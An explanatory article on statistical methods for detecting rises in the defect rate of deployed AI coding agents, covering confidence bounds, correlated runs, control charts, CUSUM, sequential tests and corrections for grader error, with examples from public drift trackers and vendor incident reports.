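Tests before a release often find no severe defects. If the true rate is p, the probability that all n runs are clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives approximately 3/n, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So if n runs produce no defects, the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 3/n, which is called the *rule of three*. Lu's formula for rare events gives the same bound.

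A period with no defects is therefore compatible with an average of up to three defects per period of that length, whether that is a day or a month. OpenAI's monitor flagged none of the 54,218 coding tasks in its GPT-6 Astra test at severity 4, which puts the upper bound on the rate of such flags at about one in 18,000. A rate that high would still mean one such run a day in the invented fleet.

A small test can rule out only high defect rates. After 1,000 clean runs, the upper bound on the severe defect rate is 0.3%, thirty times the fleet's rate of 0.01%. A configuration with the fleet's rate passes such a test 90% of the time, and one with ten times that rate still passes 37% of the time. A configuration with a 1% rate would almost never pass.

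The bound also covers only the defects that the grader catches, in runs like the ones tested. If the grader catches 69% of defects, the bound on the true rate is about 4.3/n instead of 3/n. If the test tasks never give the agent access to a customer's database, no number of clean runs can bound how often the agent deletes one.

The first severe defect does little to narrow the range of plausible rates. Lu's table for rare events gives a 90% interval of about 0.05/n to 4.7/n for one defect in n runs. For one defect in 20,000 runs, the interval is one in 390,000 to one in 4,200. A company may have good reason to stop a release after one such run because of the harm, but the run is almost no evidence that the rate has risen unless severe defects were previously rarer than about one in 390,000.

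### Runs that fail together

These formulas assume that runs fail independently, but in a real fleet they don't. A user's awkward codebase causes the same difficulties in every run, and a scheduled job may send the agent the same task each night. Runs also share machines, so one overloaded server can make many of them fail together.

Outages are the extreme case. Anthropic's *Opus 4.6 elevated rate of errors* (2026) records an 83-minute outage on 16 April that affected Claude Code and the company's other products. If the invented fleet's traffic were spread evenly over the day, about 1,150 runs would fall within an outage of that length. If one in ten of them failed, that single cause would add 115 defects, more than the total for an ordinary day.

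The *design effect* measures how much this dependence matters. Suppose runs come in groups of m, such as all the runs of one user, and let ρ be the correlation between two runs in the same group. It is 0 if the group makes no difference and 1 if the whole group always succeeds or fails together. Each run contributes p(1 − p) to the variance of the group's defect count, and each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs of runs contributes a further ρp(1 − p). The total is

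m × p(1 − p) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

The term in brackets is the design effect, which is how many times larger the variance is than it would be if the runs were independent. Dividing the number of runs by the design effect gives the *effective sample size*.

Even a tiny ρ can matter. In the earlier mixture of routine edits and large migrations, ρ is about 0.007 if each user does only one of these kinds of work. Suppose 1,000 users make 20 runs a day each:

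| Period | Runs | Effective runs if ρ = 0.007 | Effective runs if ρ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One day (m = 20) | 20,000 | 17,700 | 10,300 |
| One week (m = 140) | 140,000 | 71,000 | 17,600 |

Over a week, a correlation of 0.007 between runs by the same user halves the effective sample size. The comparison of 700 defects with 840 then has a z of 2.5 instead of 3.6, and chance would produce a gap this large about once in 90 comparisons instead of once in 2,900. With a correlation of 0.05, z falls to 1.3. Each additional day of runs from the same users helps less, because a user's hundredth run adds little to what the company already knows about that user.

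The correction is too large if the same people do the same kind of work in both weeks, because lasting differences between users cancel out. It applies in full when the two groups contain different users, such as when a staged rollout gives the new configuration to some customers first.

A company can check its own counts for dependence. NIST's *Do all the processes have the same proportion of defectives?* describes a chi-square test for whether several production runs share one defect rate, and the same test works for daily counts. Suppose a week's defect counts are 88, 104, 97, 131, 92, 109 and 79. Their average is 100, so the weekly rate looks normal. But the squared deviations from 100, each divided by the variance of 99.5, add up to 17.2. For seven independent days the expected sum is 6, and a sum of 17.2 or more would occur less than 1% of the time. Dividing 17.2 by 6 gives 2.9, a rough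 estimate of the design effect for daily counts. This estimate includes the effect of causes that come and go, such as outages, but not of differences between users who are there every day.

### A tracker that runs 50 tasks a day

MarginLab, which has no ties to the model developers, publishes a daily test of Claude Code. According to qwesr123, in *Independent Performance Tracker for Claude Code Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench-Pro*, the group started it in response to Anthropic's postmortem of September 2025. Each day it runs the latest Claude Code release, with the strongest model available, on software tasks chosen from SWE-bench Pro and reports the share solved, which falls when quality declines.

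*Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* lists how far the pass rate must move, in percentage points, before the tracker calls the change significant. The last two columns of this table give the binomial thresholds for a pass rate of 56%:

| Runs | Tracker's threshold | Baseline known | Baseline estimated from as many runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 (a day) | ±13.8 | ±13.8 | ±19.5 |
| 350 (a week) | ±4.8 | ±5.2 | ±7.4 |
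| 1,400 (four weeks) | ±2.3 | ±2.6 | ±3.7 |

On a single day, the agent could drop from solving 28 of the 50 tasks to solving 22 without crossing the alarm threshold. The daily threshold matches the formula for a known baseline, and the thresholds for longer periods trigger an alarm slightly more easily than the formula would.

At the end of January 2026, MarginLab reported that the pass rate had fallen from 58% to 54% over 655 runs, and called the fall statistically significant. In a Hacker News discussion reproduced by frontpage, the commenter crazygringo objected that MarginLab seemed to treat only one of the two rates as uncertain, and said it should have computed a confidence interval for the difference between them.

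The result depends on whether the 58% baseline is exact or estimated. If it is exact, the standard error is √(0.58 × 0.42/655), or 1.93 points, and the fall is 2.07 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a change at least that large about 4% of the time, so the fall is just significant at the 5% level. If the 58% is an estimate from another 655 runs, the standard error is 2.74 points, the fall is 1.46 standard errors, and the probability is about 15%. For the fall to be significant, the baseline would need roughly 6,000 runs, or four months at 50 a day, and the tracker's graph began only on 8 January.

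This calculation may be too strict if the 50 tasks are the same every day. The score then varies less than the binomial formula predicts, because some tasks nearly always succeed and others nearly always fail. The repeated passes by Bjarnason and colleagues are consistent with this. Their best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, whereas independent runs with a success rate between 30% and 70% would typically give a gap of six or seven points.

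Suppose Claude Code always solves 20 of MarginLab's tasks, never solves 13, and solves the other 17 half the time. The fall from 58% to 54% would then be about 2.5 standard errors, even after allowing for uncertainty in the estimated baseline. MarginLab could settle the matter by comparing results task by task, but the two overall percentages aren't enough to make that comparison.

Repeating the same tasks makes it easier to see a change on those tasks, but it doesn't make the tasks more representative of users' work. In the same example, ρ is 0.65, each task has about 13 runs, and the design effect is 8.9. The 655 runs therefore measure Claude Code's success rate on tasks of this kind in general about as precisely as 74 runs, each on a different task, would.

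The commenter ofirpress, a co-author of the original SWE-bench, similarly argued that with 50 tasks run once a day, much of the movement could be noise, some of it from overloaded servers. ofirpress would run 300 tasks five or ten times a day. Those 1,500 to 3,000 runs would lower the daily threshold to about two points if the baseline were known. Other commenters replied that a tracker should register the effects of overload, since users suffer from them too. That is a reasonable point, but a single run each day can't show whether performance was poor for an hour or all day.

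### Whether a two-day fault can explain the fall

A member of the Claude Code team joined the discussion and said a fault in the harness had been introduced on 26 January and rolled back on 28 January. They didn't say how much harm the fault had done, but later added that the team had written new tests to catch it. The fault might explain MarginLab's result.

That is unlikely. A fall of four points over 655 runs means about 26 fewer solved tasks. At 50 runs a day, a two-day fault affects about 100 runs, so the pass rate on those days would have had to drop from 58% to 32%. If the fault affected three daily tests, the rate would have had to drop to about 41%. Either drop would have exceeded the daily graph's threshold of about 14 points. The commenter antirez instead described a small decline that fluctuated. A fault that lowered the pass rate by ten points for two days would have lowered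 the overall rate by only 1.5 points.

The fault was real and probably contributed to the fall. The rest of the fall may be due to chance or another cause. One user reported problems from before 26 January, but a single user's impression is weak evidence for an earlier fault.

### "Nominal" in April

The tracker later moved to a newer model, Opus 4.6. On 6 April 2026, StanAngeloff noted in *Claude Code is unusable for complex engineering tasks with the Feb updates* that the tracker showed "Nominal". Two of Anthropic's three harmful changes, the lower effort setting and the clearing bug, were active that day.

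The tracker was poorly suited to detect either the clearing bug or the lower effort setting. A benchmark run works straight through its task, so it never sits idle long enough to trigger the bug. Anthropic had found in its own tests that the lower effort setting reduced intelligence only slightly, and its evaluations didn't at first reproduce what users were reporting.

The prompt line that Anthropic added ten days later shows how long it can take to detect a drop in a pass rate. If the 3% drop in one evaluation means three percentage points, detecting a fall from 58% to 55% with 80% power takes about 4,300 runs in each period, or 86 days at the tracker's rate. The line was in service for four days, enough time for 200 runs.

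Other measurements may show a change sooner. Lu recommends recording quantities such as response time as well as pass or fail, because they can give a more precise estimate from a smaller sample. MarginLab also publishes token use, running time and the number of tool calls. Lower reasoning effort should reduce token use on nearly every task, so the drop could be visible within days. An engineer would learn from it that the configuration had changed and roughly when, though using fewer tokens isn't itself a defect.

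## Watching the rate from day to day

The tests in the previous section compare two fixed periods once, when all the data are in. A company with an agent in service can't wait that long, because the failure rate may rise on any day and each day of delay adds defective runs. It needs a rule it can apply every morning. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) treats this problem as online change-point detection, a branch of statistics that dates from the 1950s. Statisticians judge such a rule by the average time between false alarms and the average delay before it detects a real change.

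### Testing again every morning

Suppose the company tests each day's defect count against the old rate of 0.5% and raises an alarm whenever the result is significant at the 5% level. If the rate hasn't changed, each test has a 5% chance of raising a false alarm. The chance of at least one false alarm is 51% (1 − 0.95¹⁴) within two weeks and 79% within 30 days.

Pooling all the runs since the release makes false alarms less likely, because successive tests then share most of their data and their errors overlap. But the chance of a false alarm still rises to 19% after ten tests and 32% after fifty, and a company that keeps testing indefinitely will eventually get a false alarm.

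Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, reran a test of this kind after every new observation, on a rolling window of the differences between a model grader's scores and human labels. The test raised an alarm on 75% of streams where nothing had changed. On streams with a real change, 16 of its 60 alarms came before the change.

One fix is to divide the 5% among the looks. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, tried giving half of the 5% to the first look, a quarter to the second, and so on. The tenth look then gets less than a thousandth of it. The threshold rises about as fast as the standard error shrinks, so the confidence interval stops narrowing however much data arrives. The interval does narrow if each look's share is instead proportional to one over the square of its number, but this scheme still detects changes more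 slowly than methods designed for repeated looks.

### The control chart

In the 1920s, Walter Shewhart solved this problem for factories by setting the limits so wide that daily checks rarely give a false alarm. His method relies on distinguishing two sources of variation. *Common causes* are the many small influences that are always present, such as random sampling in the model and the daily mix of easy and hard tasks. *Special causes* are particular events, such as an outage or a faulty release, and only these give engineers something recent to search for.

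A control chart plots each day's count against the long-run average, with limits three standard deviations above and below it. For the invented fleet, which averages 100 defects a day, the limits are 70 and 130. A count below 70 is also worth checking, because the grader may have stopped working.

The upper limit is the stricter of the two daily thresholds considered earlier, and it gives a false alarm about once in 450 days. If the rate rises from 0.5% to 0.6%, the alarm comes after 5.2 days on average. If the rate doubles to 1%, the alarm almost always comes on the first day.

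These limits are too narrow if runs fail together. In the earlier example of seven daily counts, the variance was about 2.9 times what independent runs would produce, which makes the standard deviation 17 instead of 10. With that much variation, the daily count would reach 130 about once in 24 days even if the failure rate stayed the same. The company should therefore set its limits from the variation it observes between ordinary days, which here gives 100 ± 51.

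The chart's main weakness is that it treats each day separately. Eight days in a row with 115 defects each would all stay below the limit of 130, although their total of 920 is more than four standard deviations above the expected 800.

### Adding up small deviations

CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum", keeps a running total of the evidence for a higher rate. After each run it computes

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + w_t),

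where w is the logarithm of how much more likely the result is at the new rate than at the old one. For a rise from 0.5% to 0.6%, a defect adds ln(0.006/0.005) = ln(1.2), or 0.182. A sound run adds ln(0.994/0.995), which subtracts about 0.001.

One defect raises the sum as much as 181 sound runs lower it. The sum therefore tends to fall at the old rate of one defect in 200 runs and to rise at 0.6%, or one in 167. Over a full day of 20,000 runs, 100 defects change the sum by −1.78, while 120 change it by +1.89. The floor at zero prevents a good month from pushing the sum so low that it would hide a later rise.

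The company raises the alarm when the sum reaches a threshold h. The diffusion approximation, which treats the sum as moving smoothly rather than in jumps, gives both averages. For h = 5, they are

delay = (h − 1 + e^−h) / 1.89 = 4.01 / 1.89 = 2.1 days,

time between false alarms = (e^h − h − 1) / 1.78 = 142.4 / 1.78 = 80 days.

The true average delay is shorter than the 2.6 days you get by dividing 5 by 1.89, because the floor stops the sum from falling below zero in the first hours. The time between false alarms grows exponentially with the threshold, while the delay grows only in proportion to it. Raising h to 7 therefore adds about one day of delay and cuts false alarms from one every 80 days to one every 610.

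| Rule | Delay, rise to 0.6% | Delay, rise to 1.0% | Time between false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control chart, 130 or more | 5.2 days | 1 day | 450 days |
| CUSUM, h = 5, updated after every run | 2.1 days | 7 hours | 80 days |
| CUSUM, h = 7, updated after every run | 3.2 days | 10 hours | 610 days |
| CUSUM, h = 5, updated once a day | 3.3 days | 1 day | about 740 days |

The last row is the fairest comparison with the control chart, because both rules use one count a day. CUSUM detects the small rise two days sooner and gives fewer false alarms. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022) note in *E-detectors* that when both rates are known, no rule with the same time between false alarms has a shorter worst-case average delay than CUSUM.

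In practice the company knows neither rate exactly. If the old rate is 0.52% rather than 0.50%, a difference within the margin of error of a two-week baseline, the time between false alarms falls from 80 days to about 24. If dependence between runs raises the variance to 2.9 times the binomial figure, the company gets a false alarm about every five days. Raising the threshold to about 11.5 would bring the interval back to 80 days, but detection would then take four to five days instead of two.

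A burst of failures can also trigger CUSUM without a lasting change. About 27 extra defects in a short time will raise the sum from zero to 5, and the 83-minute outage described earlier would add 115. The alarm is justified because something did go wrong, but the company should reset the sum once engineers have found the cause.

### A sudden jump and a slow creep

The control chart and CUSUM both catch a doubling of the failure rate within a day, so the choice between them hardly matters for a large jump. The control chart is easier to explain to the people who have to respond. CUSUM is more useful for a small, lasting jump, such as the one from 0.5% to 0.6%.

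A slow rise is harder for both the control chart and the CUSUM to detect. Suppose the defect rate rises by 0.002 percentage points a day, reaching 0.6% after 50 days. The CUSUM climbs on average only when the rate is above about 0.55%, so it still tends to fall for the first 24 days. After that it tends to climb, faster each day. Its average climb alone would bring it to the alarm level of 5 by day 36, but random variation usually triggers the alarm sooner. The control chart has about a 60% chance of raising an alarm by day 36. A second CUSUM tuned to a rise of 0.05 percentage points would detect a slow rise that levels off below 0.55%, but it needs more data.

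*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) describes the same difficulty inside single runs. Its monitor learns from healthy runs to predict features of an agent's next step. When an agent drifts slowly, each step is still predictable from the last, so a statistic with a short memory never crosses its threshold. A one-sided CUSUM does cross its threshold, because it adds up the small prediction errors.

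A moving baseline can completely hide a gradual rise in the failure rate. If the company compares each day with the average of the previous 28 days, the baseline in this example follows the rate up, about two weeks behind. The gap stays at roughly six defects a day, well within ordinary variation, while the rate keeps climbing. A fixed baseline avoids this, but it goes out of date when users bring different work. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* cites work on control charts for multi-agent systems that raises this objection to fixed baselines. A reasonable compromise is to keep the baseline fixed until someone has examined a change and decided to accept it.

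### Stopping a test early

CUSUM suits a rise that could begin at any time. When the company tests a new configuration, it knows when the change happened and wants a verdict. Abraham Wald's *sequential probability ratio test* (SPRT) gives one with fewer runs than a fixed-size test. It adds up the same steps w, but without the floor at zero, and stops at one of two boundaries:

a = ln(β/(1 − α)) and b = ln((1 − β)/α).

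Here α is the chance of a false alarm and β the chance of missing a real rise. With α = 5% and β = 20%, the boundaries are −1.56 and 2.77. The company concludes that the rate has risen to 0.6% if the sum reaches the upper boundary, and that it is still 0.5% if the sum reaches the lower one. This sequential test needs about 15,000 runs on average if the rate is unchanged and 20,000 if it has risen. A fixed-size, one-sided test with the same error rates and a known baseline needs about 33,000. CUSUM amounts to repeating the sequential test with the lower boundary at zero, restarting it whenever the sum reaches that boundary.

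*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) builds the SPRT into a tool that checks whether a change to an agent's prompt, tools or model has made the agent worse. For each test scenario, the developer sets a required success rate and the smallest drop worth detecting. The tool repeats the scenario until the evidence crosses a boundary or the budget runs out, then returns "pass", "fail" or "inconclusive". A release gate combines these verdicts, correcting for the number of scenarios tested. It blocks the release if any scenario fails and sends inconclusive results to a person.

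Bhardwaj gives a worked example with a required success rate of 90%, a ten-point drop to detect, and error rates of 5% and 10%. The reported averages are 52 runs for a sound agent and 34 for one that has got worse, but the paper's own formulas give about 54 in both cases. That is still about half the number a fixed-size test would need.

The reduction in runs was larger in the experiments, where the SPRT stopped after 22 runs instead of a fixed 100 (78% fewer) across four models and three kinds of task. But every run succeeded, and each success moves the sum by the same amount toward "pass", so the test always stopped at the same point. The result shows how quickly the method clears an agent that never fails, but not how quickly it catches one that has got worse. Bhardwaj left experiments with deliberately introduced faults for a later version.

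AgentAssay also compares "fingerprints" of each run, such as which tools the agent used and how many tokens it wrote. Bhardwaj reports that these comparisons detected changes in behaviour 86% of the time, while pass-or-fail testing detected none. Since nobody had introduced a fault, it is unclear how many of those detections a company would want to act on. The reported 100% saving comes from analysing stored runs, and Bhardwaj points out that a new version has none until somebody runs it.

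The method also assumes that runs are independent, which would not hold if responses were cached or the model were updated in the middle of a test. The small number of runs is a more basic limit for rare defects. An agent whose defect rate had doubled from 0.5% to 1% would still succeed in all 22 runs 80% of the time. AgentAssay is therefore better suited to detecting large drops on particular tasks than to tracking the fleet's overall rate. Bhardwaj leaves continuous monitoring of deployed agents to future work.

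### Evidence that stays valid whenever one stops

The SPRT's error rates hold only if the company follows the stopping rule. An *e-process* is a running measure of evidence that lets the company stop at any time, for any reason. The likelihood ratio that Sadhuka and colleagues estimate within a single run is one example.

One can picture the evidence against a fleet's old failure rate as the money of a gambler who starts with $1 and bets against that rate at fair odds. If the old rate still holds, the gambler's chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 5%.

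In the invented fleet, each defect multiplies the gambler's money by 1.2 and each sound run multiplies it by 0.999. A day with 120 defects turns $1 into $6.60, and a second such day turns that into about $44, enough to raise the alarm. The chance of a false alarm stays below 5% even if the company checks after every run, skips a weekend or extends the test because the result looks interesting.

Podkopaev and Ramdas use related mathematics to track a deployed model's *risk*, which is its average loss. If a defect counts as 1 and a sound run as 0, the risk is the defect rate. Before deployment, they compute an upper confidence bound U on the risk from labelled data. Afterwards, they update a lower bound L_t on the average risk since deployment, and they raise an alarm when

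L_t > U + ε,

where ε is the largest increase the company is willing to tolerate. The lower bound is valid at all times at once, so the chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below a chosen limit.

Because of the tolerance, the method ignores changes in the inputs that do little harm. In one experiment, Podkopaev and Ramdas trained an image classifier on clean handwritten digits and then gave it distorted ones. Of the distortions they tested, only shifting the digits consistently raised the error rate beyond the tolerance, even though it looked the mildest to a human eye.

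Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound that ignores the variance of the data, can be too loose for rare defects. For four weeks of the fleet's runs, it gives a margin of 0.16 percentage points, which is larger than the rise the company is looking for. Podkopaev and Ramdas recommend bounds that adapt to the variance, which can be several times tighter for a rate near 0.5%.

Both the e-process and the running average react slowly if the change comes late. After 30 days at the old rate, the gambler has almost nothing left and needs about 30 more days at 0.6% to reach $20. If the company tolerates a rise of 0.05 points and the rate jumps to 0.6% after 90 quiet days, the average since deployment doesn't pass 0.55% for another 90 days. Restarting the test at each release solves this for changes that come with a release. For other changes, Podkopaev and Ramdas suggest starting a new test at every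 point in time. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) offers another detector for harmful shifts, whose expected delay shrinks as the increase in risk grows.

Shin and colleagues turn the idea of constant restarts into a method they call an *e-detector*. It starts a new e-process at every run, then either takes the largest, which gives a form of CUSUM, or adds them up, which gives the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure. If the company raises the alarm when the result reaches 1/α, false alarms will be at least 1/α runs apart on average. This guarantee is weaker than the 5% limit, because a detector that keeps restarting will eventually raise a false alarm.

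The guarantee for CUSUM is far too conservative. A threshold of 5 on the logarithmic scale corresponds to 1/α = 148, which guarantees only 148 runs between false alarms, while the diffusion approximation gives 1.6 million. The Shiryaev–Roberts guarantee is much closer to the actual interval. A threshold of 1.6 million guarantees the same 80 days between false alarms, and the delay in detecting a rise to 0.6% is between two and three days by the diffusion approximation.

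The guarantee requires only that, before the change, the probability of a defect given everything seen so far never exceeds a known limit. The runs don't have to be independent, and the rate doesn't have to be constant. The company doesn't need to know the new rate, since it can average detectors tuned to different rates. In one example, Shin and colleagues looked for a rise in the win rate of the Cleveland Cavaliers, a basketball team, from at most 49% to at least 51%. With a threshold that guaranteed an average of at least 1,000 games between false alarms, the detector raised an alarm during the 2014–15 season, the first after LeBron James returned to the team.

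They also simulated a rise from 50% to 60%, with a target of 500 observations between false alarms. A CUSUM given the new rate had a worst average delay of 91 observations. The Shiryaev–Roberts detector, given only a range of 51% to 99% for the new rate, was often about as fast and sometimes faster. Defects in the fleet are a hundred times rarer, so these delays don't apply to it, but the comparison suggests that not knowing the new rate adds little delay.

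### Late and missing labels

All of these methods require labels showing which runs were defective. Podkopaev and Ramdas's method allows these labels to arrive late, in batches, and for only some of the runs. Shin and colleagues assume that every outcome is available and that outcomes arrive in order. Neither assumption is safe for a coding agent, since a user may not discover a faulty patch for a week.

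Counting unlabelled runs as sound hides a rise. Suppose reviewers and users find 60% of defects within a day and the rest over the following week. Yesterday's count averages 60 at the old rate and 72 at a rate of 0.6%, and both look like improvements on a baseline of 100. The company can instead compare yesterday's count with the counts for earlier days as they stood after one day. The rise is then 12 defects, with a standard deviation of about 8. This is weaker evidence than the full count's rise of 20 with a standard deviation of 10, but it is available a week sooner. The comparison fails if reviewers start working faster, because they will find more defects on the first day even if the agent hasn't changed.

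The order of the labels can cause false alarms too. If reviewers report defects at once but confirm sound runs only at the end of the week, a CUSUM updated as each label arrives will cross a threshold of 5 after 28 defects in a row. Waiting until a whole batch of runs has labels prevents this but makes detection slower.

Often the company can't afford to label every run. The runs it does label have to be a random sample, because if reviewers read only what a monitor flags, the share of defects they find depends on the monitor's settings. When defects are rare, detecting a rise from a random sample can be slow. A CUSUM tuned for one false alarm every 80 days takes about 15 days to detect a rise to 0.6% with 1,000 labelled runs a day, compared with two days with 20,000.

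Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, extend Podkopaev and Ramdas's method to this situation. A model labels the many runs that people haven't checked, and a small set of true labels corrects its errors:

estimated rate = average model label on unchecked runs + average of (true label − model label) on checked runs.

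The second term removes the model's bias on average, even if the model is a poor grader, but a better grader makes the estimate more precise. For example, if the model disagrees with people on 0.2% of the fleet's runs and there are many unchecked runs, the company needs about 40% as many human labels for the same precision.

In a test on question answering, Zhang and colleagues used one true label and 15 model labels at each step, and introduced harder questions at step 200. The average error rate passed the tolerated level at step 280. Their method raised the alarm at about step 500, a modest improvement on about step 530 with the true labels alone. With GPT-4.1 as the labeller, the alarm came at about step 450, still about 170 steps after the error rate passed the tolerated level.

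Li's monitor scores every item with a cheap model and a sample of items with a more expensive one, whose scores stand in for true labels. To save labels, it enlarges the sample only as evidence of a decline builds up. In tests with an artificial decline confined to one topic, this cost 21% to 28% as much as using the expensive model on every item, but detection took longer. On the faintest decline, it did no better than a fixed sample at the same cost.

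## Whether the agent, the work or the grader has changed

A company that has ruled out chance knows that its measured defect rate has risen, but not yet that the agent has got worse. To conclude that, it also needs to know that users are sending the same mix of tasks and that the grader is applying the same standard, because a change in either can raise the measured rate even if the agent hasn't changed. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) classifies AI failures in a similar way, distinguishing between unannounced updates by the provider, shifts in the inputs, and faults in the measurement.

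### Harder work, same agent

Harder work can raise the defect rate on its own, as the earlier example of large migrations showed. Suppose the invented fleet has a defect rate of 0.2% on easy tasks and 2.2% on hard ones, and the hard share grows from 15% to 20%. The overall rate rises from 0.5% (0.85 × 0.2% + 0.15 × 2.2%) to 0.6%. The tests in the previous two sections will detect this rise, and it is a real increase, since users get 20 more defective runs a day.

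*Standardising* removes the effect of the mix. The company calculates this week's defect rate separately for each type of task and then averages the results using the shares from a fixed baseline period:

standardised rate = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …,

where p is a task type's current defect rate and w is its share of the work in the baseline.

| | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | Hard share | Overall rate | Standardised rate |
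|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.20% | 2.20% | 15% | 0.50% | 0.50% |
| Harder work, same agent | 0.20% | 2.20% | 20% | 0.60% | 0.50% |
| Easier work, worse agent | 0.25% | 2.75% | 10% | 0.50% | 0.63% |

The last row shows the more dangerous case. The agent fails a quarter more often on both kinds of task, but the overall rate doesn't change because users happen to send fewer hard tasks.

Standardising usually loses little precision. For a week of runs at the 20% share, the standardised rate has a standard error of about 0.017 percentage points, slightly below the raw rate's 0.021. Precision suffers when a task type has nearly disappeared. If hard tasks fell to 1% of the work, the standard error would rise to 0.06 points, because a few hard runs would be weighted to represent 15% of the baseline.

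The company has to define task types by what it knows before a run starts, such as the size of the codebase. If it sorts runs by their number of steps instead, a release that makes the agent take unnecessary steps will move runs from the "short" group to the "long" one, and standardising will hide part of the agent's decline. Work can also get harder within a type, for example when users request migrations of older code. The standardised failure rate then rises although the agent is unchanged. Replaying a fixed set of recorded inputs avoids that problem.

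In the autumn of 2025, users complained that OpenAI's coding agent Codex had got worse around the launch of a new model. OpenAI's *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (2025) describes a full-time investigation that found no single large fault. One change was in how people used Codex. They were connecting more external tools, and a growing share of sessions ran long enough to need compaction, in which the model summarises the conversation when it runs out of room and carries on from the summary. OpenAI's tests confirmed that performance falls as a session goes through more compactions.

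Users were only part of the cause. OpenAI acknowledged that new features had encouraged some of the shift, and it found ways to improve the summaries. It also found some faults, including a bug that made the agent switch languages mid-sentence, which it believes affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. It didn't estimate how much each cause contributed to the complaints.

### A stricter grader

A grader makes two kinds of error. Its *sensitivity* (called recall earlier) is the share of defective runs it flags, and its *false-positive rate* is the share of sound runs it flags by mistake. If p is the true defect rate, Se the sensitivity and f the false-positive rate, the measured rate is

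m = Se × p + f × (1 − p).

Suppose Se is 90% and f is 0.2%. A true rate of 0.5% then gives a measured rate of 0.65%, or 130 flagged runs a day, of which 90 are defective and 40 are sound. If an engineer rewords the grader's instructions and f rises to 0.3%, the grader flags 60 sound runs instead of 40, and the measured rate rises to 0.75%. If the company still believes that f is 0.2%, it will conclude that the true rate has risen from 0.5% to about 0.61%.

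The new instructions changed the verdict on only one sound run in a thousand, but that is enough to raise the number of flags because sound runs outnumber defective ones by 199 to one. Sensitivity matters much less, since raising it from 90% to 100% would add only ten flags a day.

If the company knows both error rates, it can solve the equation for p. The result is the *Rogan–Gladen correction*, which dates from 1978:

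p = (m − f) / (Se − f).

With the new f of 0.3%, the measured 0.75% gives a true rate of 0.5% again. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply the correction to model graders. People label a calibration sample, which provides estimates of Se and f, and the confidence interval for p then includes the uncertainty in both. For n graded runs, and a calibration sample with n₀ sound and n₁ defective runs, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

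[m(1 − m)/n + (1 − p)² f(1 − f)/n₀ + p² Se(1 − Se)/n₁] / (Se − f)².

When defects are rare, the middle term dominates. With 1,000 labelled sound runs, that term alone gives the corrected rate a standard error of 0.16 percentage points, larger than the rise the company is looking for. Reducing this standard error to 0.025 points would take about 39,000 labelled sound runs.

Published calibration samples are far smaller. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a model to judge whether pairs of review comments made similar points, and checked the model on 164 labelled pairs. It wrongly matched 3 of the 94 dissimilar pairs, a false-positive rate of 3.2%, so the researchers set the corrected figure to zero whenever the raw figure was below 3.2%. This rule is reasonable for common events, but it would give a fleet with a measured rate of 0.65% a corrected rate of zero. In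 *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), one of the two error rates for a film catalogue was estimated from only three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were negative.

A poor grader causes a different problem, because the correction becomes unstable when its denominator, Se − f, is small (*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, 2026). In a test in *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025), the denominator was about 0.44, and dividing by it more than doubles any error in the numerator. The invented fleet's grader has a denominator of 0.898, so the difficulty there is that defects are rare.

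### Where to spend human labels

People can learn more from a small sample if they read flagged runs. Suppose they read 300 flagged runs from the week before the grader's instructions changed and 300 from the week after. They would confirm about 69% as defective in the first week and 60% in the second, a difference of 2.4 standard errors. Multiplying each share by the daily number of flags gives 90 confirmed defects a day in both weeks, so the extra flags in the second week were false.

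This count leaves out the defects the grader misses, so it tracks the true rate only if the grader's sensitivity stays the same. The company can check this by having the grader reread old runs that people have confirmed as defective.

The Rogan–Gladen correction still works when defects are more common in the calibration sample than in the fleet. Lee and colleagues prove this, and *Causal Judge Evaluation* confirmed it in simulations where the paper's own competing method was off by up to 14 percentage points. A company can therefore put as many defective runs in the sample as it likes.

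But the two error rates have to stay the same. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* points out that reusing a calibration for another model assumes the grader judges both models' work equally well. So, as with recall, the company needs some fresh labels after each release.

### Letting the old and new graders overlap

When the company replaces its grader, it should have the old and new graders score the same runs for a while. Any difference in scores then comes from the graders.

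Scoring the same runs with both graders also takes less data than comparing their results from different days. Suppose the old grader flags 130 of one day's runs, the new one flags 150, and 125 of these are the same. The graders disagree on 30 runs. The new grader alone flags 25 of these, and the old grader alone flags 5. The difference of 20 has a standard error of √30, or about 5.5, so it is about 3.6 standard errors from zero. If each grader had scored a different day's runs, the standard error would have been about 17, and the difference could easily have been due to chance. A model grader can give different verdicts on the same run, so the company should also run the old grader twice on the same runs to see how much disagreement is normal.

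This works for a change the company makes itself, but a grader that runs on another company's model can also change without notice. Li's monitor treats an expensive model's scores as the reference, and it uses "anchors" to guard against unannounced changes. These are a fixed set of items that people labelled before monitoring began, and the current grader rescores one of them at regular intervals. A change in the agent affects only the scores of new runs, while a change in the grader also affects the anchors' scores. Liu (2026) reports in *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* that this method identified the cause correctly in all 240 of Li's tests. A small set of anchors will catch only large changes. With 1,000 anchors labelled as sound, a rise in the false-positive rate from 0.2% to 0.3% means one extra flag. Regrading a whole day of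 archived runs can detect smaller changes, and it needs human labels only to decide which verdicts are right.

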